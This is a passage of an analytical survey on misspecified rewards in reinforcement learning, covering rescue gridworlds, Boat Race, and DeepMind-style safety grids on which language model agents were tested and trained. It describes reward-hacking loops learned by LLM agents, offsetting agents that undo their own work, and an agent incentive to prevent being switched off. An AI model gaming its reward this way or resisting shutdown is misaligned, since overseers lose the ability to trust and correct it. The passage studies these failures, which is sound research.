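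This protection is also why the method cannot supply the ethical aim by itself. Suppose the potential in the river example is the number of people safe. Pulling the person out then gives a reward of 0.9, each further step with the person on the bank gives −0.1, and pushing them in gives −1. An agent has a return of zero whether it rescues the person and stops, repeatedly rescues them and pushes them back in, or leaves them in the river. In the first case, it gains 0.9 and then loses 0.1 per step for ever, which comes to 0.9 after discounting. In the second, each gain of 0.9 is followed a step later by a loss of 1, which is also worth 0.9 after discounting. In the third, it gains and loses nothing.

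| Reward | Leave the person in the river | Rescue once and stop | Rescue and push in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per rescue | 0 | 1 | 5.26 |
| 1 per rescue, −0.5 per push | 0 | 1 | 2.89 |
| 1 for the first rescue only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Change in the number of people safe | 0 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 1 per step for each safe person | 0 | 10 | 5.26 |
| Potential-based shaping alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Potential-based shaping is meant to speed up learning on a task whose reward is already right, where it is useful that equally good policies stay tied. If the task reward leaves out effects on people, the shaping will not correct the omission. In Wu and Lin's milk grid, a potential-based bonus would leave all 48,620 shortest routes equally good, including those that run over quiet babies. Their own bonus can favour the considerate routes only because it is not potential-based.

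The potential-based reward, γN(*s′*) − N(*s*), and the reward for changes in the number safe, N(*s′*) − N(*s*), differ only by (1 − γ)N(*s′*), or 0.1 points per step for each safe person. The agent's whole incentive to rescue anybody comes from that small difference. A designer who added the missing γ, hoping to gain the theorem's protection, would remove that incentive.

Designers need to take extra care when episodes can end, because the guarantee requires the potential to be zero in every state that ends one. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) follows this rule. If the designer of the river world used a potential of −1 while the person is in the water and 0 otherwise, and a drowning ended the episode, the potential would rise from −1 to 0 when the person drowned. The agent would then gain 1 point, the same as for a rescue.

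### Loops in trained agents

None of the studies discussed here reports a trained agent that endangered people in order to rescue them, so for now that exploit is only an inference from the arithmetic above. However, researchers have trained agents that fell into loops with the same structure, in which the agent earns a reward for a move it can then undo with little or no penalty.

The closest parallel comes from Khabibullaev and Dandekar's navigation experiments. Their agent had to cross a nine-by-nine grid to reach a goal and could see only a small area around itself. One kind of map had a wall with a single opening across the agent's path, and the other had a line of lava with a single gap. Some agents received a bonus for every move that reduced their straight-line distance to the goal, with no penalty for moving away. The bonus counts progress in the same way that the river reward counts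 rescues.

After three million training steps, none of the 20 runs with this bonus had learned the task. When Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested the agents by having them always take their highest-rated move, nearly every episode contained a loop. They calculated that stepping back and forth between two neighbouring cells yielded about 2 points after discounting, comparable to the return from reaching the goal. They also built a potential-based reward from the same straight-line distances, so that moving away subtracted what moving closer had added. With this reward, agents reached the goal in 97 per cent of final tests on the wall maps and 61 per cent on the lava maps. Since everything else about the training was the same, the lack of a penalty for moving away probably caused the failure.

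The potential-based agents also had problems. Their potential was negative everywhere except at the end of an episode, so stepping into lava, which ended the episode, gave them an immediate bonus. Halfway along the route this bonus was about 0.5, while a step in the right direction earned at most 0.12. The theorem still held, so an agent that had finished learning would have had no reason to die. But during the first 500,000 steps, agents with the straight-line potential died in 53 per cent of training episodes, compared with 23 per cent for agents with no bonus. The theorem covers only which policy is best and doesn't limit the damage an agent does while finding it, which would be a serious limitation if the agent learned to rescue people outside a simulation.

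Both designers and language models still write rewards with this fault. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reward code for an agent that had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One resulting reward gave the agent 0.02 points for every step forward. The agent walked in circles and completed the task only about 5 per cent of the time. A one-time bonus prevents this, but Wang and colleagues point out that it can still change which route the agent prefers.

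### Boat Race

The best-known loop of this kind in a gridworld is in Boat Race, which Leike and colleagues modelled on a fault in the video game CoastRunners. The agent steers a boat around a track and should complete clockwise laps as quickly as possible. Some tiles carry arrows, and the boat earns 3 points whenever it enters one in the direction of its arrow. It loses 1 point for every step. The hidden performance score is the number of clockwise steps minus anticlockwise steps.

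An agent can enter an arrow tile, back out and enter it again. Entering earns 3 − 1 = 2 points and backing out costs 1, so the agent gains 1 point every two steps, or 25 points over 50 steps, while its hidden performance stays at about zero. Leike and colleagues state that this loop earns as much reward as driving round the track, so laps must also earn about half a point per step.

Boat Race is therefore a milder case than the river. In the river, the loop earns five times as much reward as the behaviour the designers wanted, so an agent that learns well will choose it. In Boat Race, looping and completing laps both earn the maximum reward. Leike and colleagues' agents probably settled on the loop because it involves only two cells and an agent can discover it almost at once, after which switching to laps would earn no extra reward.

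Leike and colleagues suggest that one way to understand the flaw is that the reward is not potential-based. A potential that depended only on the boat's position would remove the reward for looping, but also the reward for laps, because a completed lap returns the boat to where it started. To reward laps, the state would have to include the number completed, and the potential would have to rise with each one. The designer would then be rewarding laps directly, which is what the arrows were supposed to do.

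### Language models in the same gridworlds

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted Boat Race and eight other grids from the same suite into text. At each step the model received a map drawn in characters, the symbol for its own position, the four possible moves, and a record of its last four observations and actions. It wrote out its reasoning and chose a move. The prompt did not mention the goal, the rewards or safety, so that the model would explore the grid rather than recognize a familiar test and imitate safe behaviour. The researchers shortened episodes to 50 steps to save computation.

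Çağatan and Zhao first tested four models without further training. These were OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, "Instruct" and "Thinking", the second of which reasons at greater length before answering. On Boat Race, Qwen3-Thinking completed laps, with a hidden score of 48.42 and an observed reward of 24.07. GPT-5-mini scored 12.66 hidden and 9.43 observed. In the episode they illustrate, GPT-5-mini began alternating between two cells after step 36 and continued to the end, even though its reasoning included a statement that it had been oscillating.

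GPT-5-mini's behaviour looks more like a model getting stuck than a model maximizing a count, though the paper presents it as an exploit of the reward. A model that only looped would have had a hidden score of about 0 and an observed score of about 25. On average, GPT-5-mini made some progress round the track, and it earned far less reward than the loop offers and less than the model that drove round properly. The prompt also gave it no information about reward, so it could not have learned that the arrow tile was worth returning to.

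Çağatan and Zhao tried several changes to see whether the results depended on the set-up. Letting Qwen3-Instruct write as much as Qwen3-Thinking did not help: its hidden score went from −9.06 to −10.2. Setting GPT-5-mini to reason with high effort raised its score to 21.2. When they told Qwen3-Instruct that its goal was to complete laps, its score rose to 21.96. They emphasize that this was still well below the 48.42 that Qwen3-Thinking reached without being told. But the instruction closed just over half of the gap between the two models, which suggests that not knowing the task explains a good part of the poor result.

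#### Training on the observed reward

The training experiments are better evidence because their reward did affect the model. Çağatan and Zhao trained versions of an older model, Qwen2.5-Instruct, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They used GRPO, a method that runs the model several times from the same starting point (four times here), compares the total rewards, and makes the choices from the better runs more likely.

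At every size, the model settled into moving back and forth over a single arrow tile. For the two larger sizes, observed reward levelled off at about 22 and hidden performance ended near 0. This is a clear Goodhart failure, since the model could have earned about the same reward with a hidden score of nearly 50. The run with the largest model stopped before training had fully converged because the computing budget was limited.

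Training still improved the boat's hidden performance. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model scored −23.08 on hidden performance and −24.20 on observed reward, and the 14-billion-parameter model scored −28.68 and −35.24. Both mostly drifted the wrong way round the track. Training raised their hidden scores by more than 20 points before the gains stopped, and raised their observed rewards by about twice as much. Çağatan and Zhao conclude in general that optimizing the reward "fails to improve, and can degrade" hidden performance, but their own baseline for Boat Race does not support this.

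The paper's explanation of the failure also needs correcting. It attributes the failure to poor exploration, in which the model finds the loop immediately and never tries the "globally optimal" policy of completing laps. Laps are best for hidden performance, but they earn about the same observed reward as the loop. The model that completed laps earned 24.07, the trained models earned about 22 in their loop, and a loop can earn at most 25 in 50 steps. The paper's table estimates the maximum observed reward at about 50, which would be right for the 100-step episodes of the original suite. With 50 steps, a model that discovered laps would have had almost no reason to switch to them, so better exploration would not reliably fix the failure.

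This affects how to read the remedies that failed. Çağatan and Zhao tried:

- a variant of the training method that compares individual moves made from the same state, instead of whole runs
- a prompt that encouraged the model to visit unexplored areas and question the obvious move
- a longer record of past steps, ten instead of two
- a bonus for randomness in the model's output, known as entropy regularization.

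They report Boat Race results only for the randomness bonus. At a low setting the model learned the same loop, and at a setting ten times higher it produced incoherent text. They tested the other remedies on different grids, where the exploration prompt delayed the unsafe behaviour but did not prevent it. The results do not show that the loop would survive every remedy, but the near-tie in rewards gives little reason to expect that any of them would stop it.

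#### The other grids

Four more of the grids have a hidden score that differs from the observed reward. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut to the goal crosses a penalty tile. The observed reward subtracts 30 points for crossing it only when a supervisor is present, which happens in half of the episodes, while the hidden score subtracts them either way. Tomato Watering is the garden with the bucket. In Safe Interruptibility, one cell on the way to the goal halts the agent half of the time unless the agent first presses a button that disables the cell, and the hidden score counts only episodes without an interruption. In Sokoban, the agent has to move a box out of its way, and the hidden score subtracts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. The scores below are for the models without further training, with the hidden score first and the observed reward second.

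| Grid | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-Instruct | Qwen3-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat Race | −14.00 / −18.98 | 12.66 / 9.43 | −9.06 / −19.94 | 48.42 / 24.07 |
| Absent Supervisor | 0.41 / 14.81 | 13.39 / 28.09 | 5.39 / 22.49 | 12.30 / 25.80 |
| Tomato Watering | 3.64 / 10.72 | 3.41 / 13.26 | 5.01 / 5.01 | 3.78 / 7.78 |
| Safe Interruptibility | −45.92 / −46.55 | −17.77 / −33.36 | 30.41 / −8.92 | 41.27 / −1.64 |
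| Sokoban | 28.52 / 37.42 | 34.78 / 41.18 | 34.10 / 42.40 | 22.82 / 32.32 |

Çağatan and Zhao found that in Absent Supervisor all four models preferred the short cut whether or not the supervisor was there, so the gaps do not show that models misbehave when nobody is watching. A model that always took the short cut would have a gap of 15 points, half of the 30-point punishment, and GPT-5-mini's is 14.7. Sokoban deserves more attention than they give it. They say their interpretation of it does not depend on a large gap, but the gaps range from 6.4 to 9.5 points and the largest possible penalty is 10, so the models must often have left the box in a corner.

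A model can also get a good hidden score by accident. Qwen3-Thinking scored 41.27 on Safe Interruptibility, but in its written reasoning it misidentified the interruption cell as an object to collect. When the cell halted it, the model wrote that the object "must have been picked up".

In the remaining four grids, the observed reward and the hidden score are the same. All the models did well at reaching a goal on an island without touching water and at walking past the whisky to the gold. They did fairly well at guessing which of two boxes held a reward, scoring between 22 and 38. Three of the four did badly at getting round a lava lake whose edge had moved, and the best of them, Qwen3-Thinking, averaged −6.54. GPT-5-mini sometimes misjudged which column of the text map it was in and walked into the lava.

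Training fixed the lava grid for models of all sizes. On the island, the smaller models learned to head for the water. They seem to have treated it as the goal, and because drowning ended the episode, they lost fewer points by drowning quickly than by walking for a long time without reaching the goal. One of the 14-billion-parameter runs learned to reach the real goal, but the result did not hold across runs. Training on Absent Supervisor left the 14-billion-parameter model with a gap of roughly 15 points between its observed reward (about 40) and its hidden score (about 25).

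### The vase on the conveyor belt

An agent can have a reason to undo a rescue even if doing so doesn't lead to a second reward. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) built a grid in which a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. Some agents took it off, collected the points and put it back on the belt to be destroyed, a behaviour known in the paper as *offsetting*.

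The reward is an event count because the agent earns it when it removes the vase and loses nothing if the vase later breaks. But the reward alone did not make the agent put the vase back. An agent trained only on the 50 points scored 0.98, where 1 means it saved the vase and left it alone. The agent put the vase back because of an *impact penalty*, which researchers add to a reward to discourage an agent from disturbing its surroundings. At each step, the penalty is proportional to the difference between the current state and some baseline state.

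In the version that failed, the baseline was the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The vase would have broken in that case, so an intact vase counts as a disturbance, and the agent continues to lose points for it after the rescue. By putting the vase back, the agent keeps its 50 points and ends the penalty. The same reward and penalty would favour pulling a drowning person from a river and then putting them back, because they would have drowned without the agent.

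Krakovna and colleagues tried eight strengths for each penalty and kept the one that performed best. Several versions still scored 0, so a badly chosen weight wasn't the whole problem. The behaviour disappeared in versions that penalized only irreversible changes, because taking the vase off the belt is reversible and so incurred no penalty to offset. It also disappeared when they used the starting state, in which the vase is intact, as the baseline. But with that baseline, some agents in a similar grid took a dish of sushi off the belt before it could reach a hungry customer, because eating the sushi is irreversible.

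They preferred to compare the current state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing on only its last step. The agent then incurs the penalty once, when it removes the vase, and cannot undo the penalty by putting the vase back. All the penalties that used this baseline performed well on the vase task.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), written two years later by some of the same researchers, describes a problem with this solution. An agent opens the front door to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside the house. With the step-by-step baseline, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door and gains nothing by closing it, so it has no reason to close it. Closing the door also undoes the agent's own action, but here anyone would want that. The difference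 is that opening the door was only a means to the task, whereas saving the vase from the belt was the task itself.

For the conveyor-belt case, they propose a state-based reward, which gives the agent 1 point in every state where the vase is intact. The agent would then lose all the later points if it put the vase back on the belt. This is the same repair as rewarding each safe step in the river case, which made the lasting rescue worth 10 and the loop 5.26.

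Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, raise three objections to rewarding an agent for leaving its finished work in place. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore other damage. Many tasks have no single state that marks their completion. An agent that keeps earning points after it has finished has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. The paper concludes that offsetting, in which an agent undoes its own work, remains an unsolved problem.

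The objection about switching off applies to the river. If an agent with the per-step reward is switched off straight after the rescue, it has collected only 1 of a possible 10 points. An agent rewarded for the change in the number of people safe has collected its full point by then, so it loses nothing by being switched off unless there are more people to save. The same kind of reward might work for the vase. If the agent lost 50 points whenever it put the vase back, it would leave the vase alone as long as the impact penalty it could avoid was less than 50. Neither Krakovna and colleagues nor Lindner and colleagues tested that combination of reward and penalty.

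## Rescue counts that leave out other harm

A reward that counts each rescue exactly once can still favour bad behaviour because it counts only rescues. An agent can hurt a bystander on the way to a rescue, or abandon the person its user sent it to save to rescue someone nearer, without lowering its total. The total also does not show who put the rescued people in danger.

### Harm on the way to a rescue

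Dargasz measured the first of these problems in trained agents. In 1,000 test episodes of the main bridge agent, which had learned to put rescuing people above not pushing them, somebody ended up in the river 631 times, and the agent earned the rescue reward every time. It also pushed a person off the bridge in 44 episodes, each time while hurrying to a rescue, but the rescue total is perfect with or without these pushes. They were apparently unnecessary, since the agent could have waited a step for the bridge to clear and still arrived in time.

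The agent gets the reward only when the river is empty, so it saves the nearest person first, and that may be the one it has just pushed in. The person it set out to save then has to wait.

Dargasz trained a second agent on a single reward that combined the delivery, rescues and a penalty for pushing. In 1,000 episodes it pushed nobody and made 874 rescues, which is fewer pushes and more rescues than the first agent. The rescue totals are not really comparable, because both agents made a rescue in every episode in which somebody fell in, and the second agent had more chances to do so. It had learned where a person walking along the shore would fall, and it went there and waited. The first agent had often delivered its package before the fall, and neither total includes people who fall in after the episode ends.

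In further tests, Dargasz made drowning and pushing matters of chance and started each of 1,000 trials at the point where the two duties conflict. With a 0.1 chance of drowning at each step, the first agent pushed somebody in 456 times and earned the rescue reward 761 times. With a 0.3 chance, it pushed somebody in 450 times and earned the reward 413 times. Its ranking of the duties did not change with the odds. Dargasz defends the ranking on the ground that the judge who taught it did not know the odds. That is a fair defense of the judge, but it does not reduce the harm to the people on the bridge.

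Drowned people disappear from the map, so the printed formula would reward the agent when the last person in the river drowned. The code evidently works differently, since the agent earned fewer rewards when more people drowned.

### The assigned victim and the nearer one

*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) studies when a rescue vehicle should depart from its orders. Its agents plan but do not learn. They all use the same planner, which breaks a task into smaller tasks until it reaches single moves, and they differ only in their rules for changing the plan along the way. The results therefore show how agents behave when a fixed decision rule uses a rescue count, not what training on that count would produce.

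The team generated 1,000 random scenarios in a world called Mini Search-and-Rescue. Each scenario has a 20-by-20 grid with five victims, five 4-by-4 hazard zones, and a safe haven in the lower right corner. The user assigns the agent one of the victims. The agent must reach a victim within 45 time units to pick them up, and it can carry two people at once. A rescue counts when the agent delivers the person to the haven. Entering a hazard cell breaks a norm.

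Three of the five agents will stop for other victims within five cells of them. They decide with this formula:

U = 100 × rescued + 50 × carrying − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

The agent calculates what U would be just after it drove to the other victim and picked them up. If that is higher than the current U, it goes, then normally resumes its trip to the assigned victim. The agent that also protects its assignment first checks that it could still reach the assigned victim in time.

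Suppose 20 time units remain and the assigned victim is 18 steps straight ahead, with another person one step beyond. A third person is five clear steps to the side. Picking up the third person adds 50 for carrying someone and subtracts 5 for time, a gain of 45, so the agent turns aside. It is then 23 steps from the assigned victim with 15 time units left. The assigned victim and the person beyond will both die, but their deaths come after the state the agent evaluated, so they subtract nothing from the 45.

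If the agent had driven straight on, it would have saved two people instead of one. Under its formula, the extra rescue is worth 100 points and the avoided death another 100, so the detour lowers the final value of U by about 200 points. The formula would have given the right answer if the agent had applied it to the end of the mission.

#### Results

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues ran every agent on the same scenarios under two conditions. Entering a hazard cell broke the norm in both, but it took extra time only in the first (six time units instead of one). The table gives the share of assigned rescues each agent completed in the second condition.

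| Agent | Stops for others | Avoids hazards | Protects its assignment | Assigned rescues completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | no | no | no | 1.000 |
| Utilitarian | yes | no | no | 0.633 |
| Deontic | no | yes | no | 0.811 |
| Utilitarian-Deontic | yes | yes | no | 0.507 |
| Dutiful | yes | yes | yes | 0.811 |

With the time penalty, the Amoral agent completed 72.6% of its assigned rescues, fewer than the Deontic agent (81.3%) or the Dutiful agent (81.2%). The penalty raised the time needed to drive straight across a hazard zone from 4 units to 24, more than half the deadline, so going around was often quicker. The Dutiful agent saved the most people in this condition. The Utilitarian agent completed the fewest assigned rescues, broke the norm most often, and saved fewer people than the Utilitarian-Deontic agent.

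The three agents that avoid hazards never broke the norm in either condition, but this record leaves out failed rescues. Without the time penalty, the Amoral agent reached every assigned victim, so distance alone never made a rescue impossible. The Deontic and Dutiful agents still failed in about 19 per cent of scenarios. The hazard zones cover up to 80 of the 400 cells, or 20 per cent, so most of these failures probably involved victims inside a zone that the agents would not enter.

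#### Short-sighted planning or a bad count?

Without the time penalty, the Utilitarian-Deontic agent saved an average of 1.361 people per scenario, and the Dutiful agent saved 1.540. Over 1,000 scenarios, the Utilitarian-Deontic agent saved about 507 assigned victims and 854 other people, while the Dutiful agent saved about 811 and 729. By making detours, the Utilitarian-Deontic agent saved about 125 more other people but 304 fewer assigned victims.

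The Utilitarian-Deontic agent did worse on the rescue count as well as on its duty, which points to short-sighted planning more than to a Goodhart failure, where the agent would have raised the count at the expense of its duty. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues conclude that keeping commitments is a separate dimension of moral behaviour. That may be right, but in this world the commitment also makes up for a planner that plans only one pick-up ahead.

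A planner that looked further ahead would still abandon some assigned victims. Suppose that, in the example above, the person beyond the assigned victim were instead in a cell beside the person at the side. The detour would then save two people and driving on would save one, so the detour would score higher even at the end of the mission, because the formula does not include the assignment. If the designers think the user's request should bind the agent in such a case, the formula is wrong and better planning will not fix it. The published averages do not show how often this happened.

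Another weakness of the comparison is that some of the Dutiful agent's advantage may come from a cap on extra rescues rather than from its deadline check. The Dutiful agent can make at most one extra rescue per mission, while the Utilitarian-Deontic agent has no such limit. The vehicle carries two people, so the cap keeps a place free for the assigned victim, whereas the Utilitarian-Deontic agent can fill both places with people it meets on the way. Testing a version with the deadline check but no cap would have separated the two effects.

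### Two points for killing a hostage

Short-sighted planning does more damage when the more immediate reward comes from a harmful act. *Deceptive Games* (Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues, 2018) presents a set of small video games whose rewards lead a player away from the best strategy. In one, SisterSaviour, a scorpion guards three hostages. The player earns 2 points for killing a hostage and 1 for rescuing one. Defeating the scorpion earns 14 points, but only a player who has rescued all three hostages can do it.

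Killing all three hostages earns 6 points and loses the game. Rescuing them and defeating the scorpion earns 3 + 14 = 17 points. The paper gives 20 as the score for rational play, which does not match the points it lists for one scorpion. Over a whole game, rescuing the hostages scores higher than killing them, as the designers intended, and a player goes wrong only by giving too little weight to what comes later.

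A small change in the discount factor can determine whether the best policy is to kill the hostages or rescue them. Suppose the player reaches the hostages at steps 5, 10 and 15 and could defeat the scorpion at step 25. Killing the hostages gains an extra point for each. At a discount factor of 0.9, these extra points are worth 1.15 in total and the scorpion's 14 points are worth 1.01, so the best policy is to kill the hostages. At a discount factor of 0.95, the extra points are worth 1.84 and the scorpion's points 3.88, so the best policy is to rescue the hostages.

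Anderson and colleagues tested 36 game-playing programs, most of them competition entries, ten times each. These programs search ahead with a model of the game and were not trained on it. Only 14 of the 360 runs reached the rational score. When the team extended the tests of 25 programs to 20 runs each, 32 of the 500 runs reached it, 12 of them by a single tree-search program. The programs rarely found the good strategy, but the results do not show that they usually chose the bad one. A run could also fail because the scorpion caught the player, and Anderson and colleagues do not report how many of the other runs killed hostages.

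Learning agents can make the same kind of mistake. *"Superstition" in the Network* (Bontrager, Khalifa et al., 2019) trained the A2C algorithm on four of the other games. In one, the player must choose between a path with a few coins nearby and a path with more coins further away. A2C learned to take the path with more coins on the smallest map, but took the nearer coins on the largest. The paper did not train A2C on SisterSaviour, so it is unknown how a trained agent would treat the hostages.

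Only the 14 points for the scorpion make rescuing the hostages score higher than killing them. Without those points, killing the hostages would earn 6 points and rescuing them 3, and more foresight would make the agent kill them more reliably.

### Who caused the harm

Designers who penalize harm as well as reward rescues have to decide whether to count harm that the agent merely allowed. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained agents in trolley gridworlds using counts that included allowed harm and counts that left it out. The trolley moves one cell per step towards X people on the track. If the agent is standing on a switch when the trolley reaches a fork, the trolley turns and hits whoever is on the side track. In some versions, the agent can instead push a large man onto the track, which stops the trolley and harms the man.

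One count, called utilitarian, includes every harm. The other, called deontological after theories that judge actions by rules, includes only harm that the agent causes.

| What the agent does | All harm | Only harm the agent causes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so the trolley hits X people | −X | 0 |
| Diverts the trolley into one person | −1 | −1 |
| Diverts the trolley into two people | −2 | −1 |
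| Pushes the large man | −1 | −4 |

The count of all harm favours diverting the trolley into one person whenever X is greater than 1. When the side track holds two people and the large man is within reach, it favours pushing him. The count of caused harm favours doing nothing in every case, even when X is 10, the highest number in the experiments. On its own, it would give an agent no reason to rescue anybody. Diverting the trolley into two people also adds no more to this count than diverting it into one, so it is not strictly a count of people.

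In these worlds the trolley is already moving when the episode begins, so the agent cannot be to blame for it. If the agent could release the trolley and did so, a count of the harm it caused should include the X injuries that result if it then stands by. Diverting the trolley into one person would then be the better choice. To learn this, the agent would need a state that records who released the trolley. The state would also need to record whether a person in the river slipped or the agent pushed them, because the person looks the same in both cases.

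#### Combining the two counts

Ecoffet and Lehman were mainly interested in agents that are unsure which moral theory is right. Such an agent can give each theory a weight, or *credence*, and maximize the weighted sum, but the result depends on an arbitrary choice of how large a deontological penalty is relative to an injury. With equal credences and a penalty of −1 for diverting the trolley into one person, the agent diverts it when X is greater than 2. A penalty of −10 expresses the same preference within the deontological theory, but X would then have to exceed 11, so the agent would never divert the trolley in these experiments.

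The experiments also tested two methods that do not depend on these units. The first gave each theory a budget of votes. The theory with the higher credence won regardless of how many people were on the track, and the agent almost never chose the compromise of diverting the trolley into two people instead of pushing the man. The second method rescaled each theory's scores to have the same average spread, and the agent did choose the compromise. However, adding a "doomsday" action that harms 300 people changed the agent's choice between the other options, even though doomsday is never the best option under either theory. Its very low score widened the spread of the utilitarian scores, so the difference between one injury and several counted for less after rescaling.

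In one experiment, the agent had to lie to a guard before it could reach the large man. With ordinary Q-learning, it often lied and then did not push him, so it did harm without achieving the rescue. The utilitarian estimate for lying assumed that the utilitarian theory would also control the next move, but the other theory outvoted it. A Sarsa-style update fixed this almost entirely, as it did for the whisky-drinking agent in DeepMind's grid.

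Ecoffet and Lehman used one training run for each variant, and where training was unstable they selected the result they thought most representative. Their experiments are therefore better at illustrating how the counts behave than at measuring how often something goes wrong.

*The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) shows the same division between the counts in driving. It defines one penalty proportional to the number of pedestrians hit and another of 100 points for swerving into anybody, which does not apply to people hit straight ahead, however many there are. Both penalties were off by default, and the main agent learned largely from the preferences of two human raters. It chose the action with the fewest casualties in only 42.5 per cent of test cases, and often sacrificed itself instead. Two raters' preferences cannot show what people in general want, but they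 suggest that a casualty count leaves out something at least some people care about.

### Rewarding what others can expect

Instead of adding each omitted harm to the reward by hand, a designer can reward the agent for how well other people will be able to do afterwards. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, developed this idea for an agent that acts first and leaves the world to others. At each step, the agent receives its own task reward multiplied by a weight α₁. On the last step, it also receives

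γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′)

where s′ is the state it leaves behind. Each V is a possible *value function*, which gives the return that somebody else can expect from that state, and P(V) is the probability that this function is the right one. The weight α₂, which they call a caring coefficient, sets how much others matter.

This would fix the rescue count on the frozen lake. People left on the ice would not survive, so pulling them out of the water and leaving them there would earn nothing, but carrying them to the hut would earn a reward. It would also count people the agent pushed off a bridge or left behind, without a separate rule for each case.

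Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested the method in a kitchen where two agents cook one after the other. They compared it with using no added reward and with a version, adapted from Krakovna and colleagues' work on future tasks, that assumes both cooks have the same abilities. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the extra steps for the first cook, then for the second.

| Task | No added reward | Assumes equal abilities | Uses the next cook's abilities |
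|---|---|---|---|
| Salad: close the fridge | 0, next cook fails | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut: clean up for a cook with an allergy | 0, next cook fails | 1, next cook fails | 2, 0 |
| Salt: put it back within reach | 0, next cook fails | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies: preheat the oven | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

The considerate agent took one or two extra steps and prevented every failure. The version that assumed equal abilities wiped down the kitchen but did not disinfect it, because the first cook had no allergy. It also put the salt on a high shelf that only the first cook could reach easily.

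#### How much to care

Putting more weight on others can leave even the group worse off. In another grid, two agents needed the same key, one after the other, to make a box. When the weight α₂ was zero, the first agent left without returning the key, so the second could not work. A small weight was enough to make the first agent return the key, which reduced its own reward only slightly. At higher weights, it also carried materials for the second agent and lost more reward than the second agent gained, so their average reward fell.

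The same problem occurs in a grid with a garden. Agent 2 loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through its garden. When agent 1's reward gives agent 2's points a weight of 1, agent 1 walks round the garden. When the weight is 10, agent 1 also loses 50 points of its own to build a fence that keeps agent 3 out. The fence saves agent 2 20 points but makes agent 3 walk further, so the three agents together end up more than 30 points worse off. Building it still increases agent 1's weighted reward, because the 20 points saved count as 200.

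The method also leaves open whether an agent should help others or only avoid harming them. One variant does not reward the agent for making others better off than they were at the start. If a person is already drowning when the episode begins, their expected return is zero, and the agent gets no reward under this variant for saving them. The standard version rewards the rescue, but it treats harm the agent causes the same as harm it allows, so it would favour pushing the large man in the trolley grid.

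#### Where the estimates come from

In the kitchen, the researchers told the agent what the next cook wanted and could do. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with wrong estimates may fail to help people or even harm them. Other methods don't need this information because the agent puts itself in the other's place.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in a grid based on a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 for each step. On a map where the vat stood on the shortest path, an agent trained on this reward alone rescued the person in 98.7 per cent of episodes, but it also smashed an empty vat in the same place about 96 per cent of the time. When saving the person required a short detour, it never did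 so. Someone who saw only the rescue count from the first map could wrongly conclude that the agent had learned to help the person.

Adding a penalty for side effects stopped the agent from smashing vats, but rescues on the first map fell to 0.3 per cent. Tong and colleagues then added a reward based on how good or bad the other person's position would be for the agent itself. With both terms, the agent rescued the person in more than 99 per cent of episodes on both maps and left the empty vat intact about as often. It could judge the person's position because it could climb into a vat itself and had learned that it would then be stuck for the rest of the episode. An agent that cannot drown would have no such experience for judging the position of a person in a river.

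More recent work also relies on an agent's own value function to estimate another agent's returns. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) adds the other agent's expected return to the agent's own, estimating it by swapping the two agents' roles in the agent's value function. This requires both agents to have the same actions and follow the same game logic. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) deals with agents that compare what each has earned so far. That comparison undervalues the position of an agent that has just cleaned a river and will be rewarded when apples grow, so the method adds an estimate of future earnings, also made with the observing agent's own value function.

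Even with accurate estimates, an agent that has done damage may gain by never finishing, because the considerate agent's reward includes the effect on others only when the episode ends. If each step has a reward of −1 and the discount factor is 0.9, continuing forever has a return of −10, which is better than ending at once with a penalty of 20 for the state of the world. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that the best policy always finishes if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward and finishing is possible. Most of the rescue agents described so far were trained with a discount factor below 1, so the proof would not cover them.

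## Harm penalties that agents avoid without avoiding harm

The considerate agent that never finishes its episode avoids its penalty, but the damage it did remains. Agents can avoid penalties for individual harms in similar ways. An agent that loses points whenever the detector registers a harm can often keep the recorded total low without preventing any harm.

### Paying the penalty

A penalty lowers the reward for a harmful act but does not rule the act out. If the act earns *g* points and the penalty is *p*, an agent that maximizes return will commit the harm whenever *g* is greater than *p* and no harmless act earns more than the difference. With a gain of 200 and a penalty of 150, each repetition of the act adds 50 points to the agent's return.

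In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) searched for a penalty large enough to prevent this in Pac-Man. Pac-Man earns 10 points for each food pellet and 500 for clearing the maze. It loses 1 point per step and 500 if either of two ghosts catches it. Eating a power pellet makes the ghosts "scared" for a while, during which Pac-Man can eat them for 200 points each. A "vegan" rule forbids eating ghosts. Agents trained without the rule ate about 3.7 of a possible four ghosts per game.

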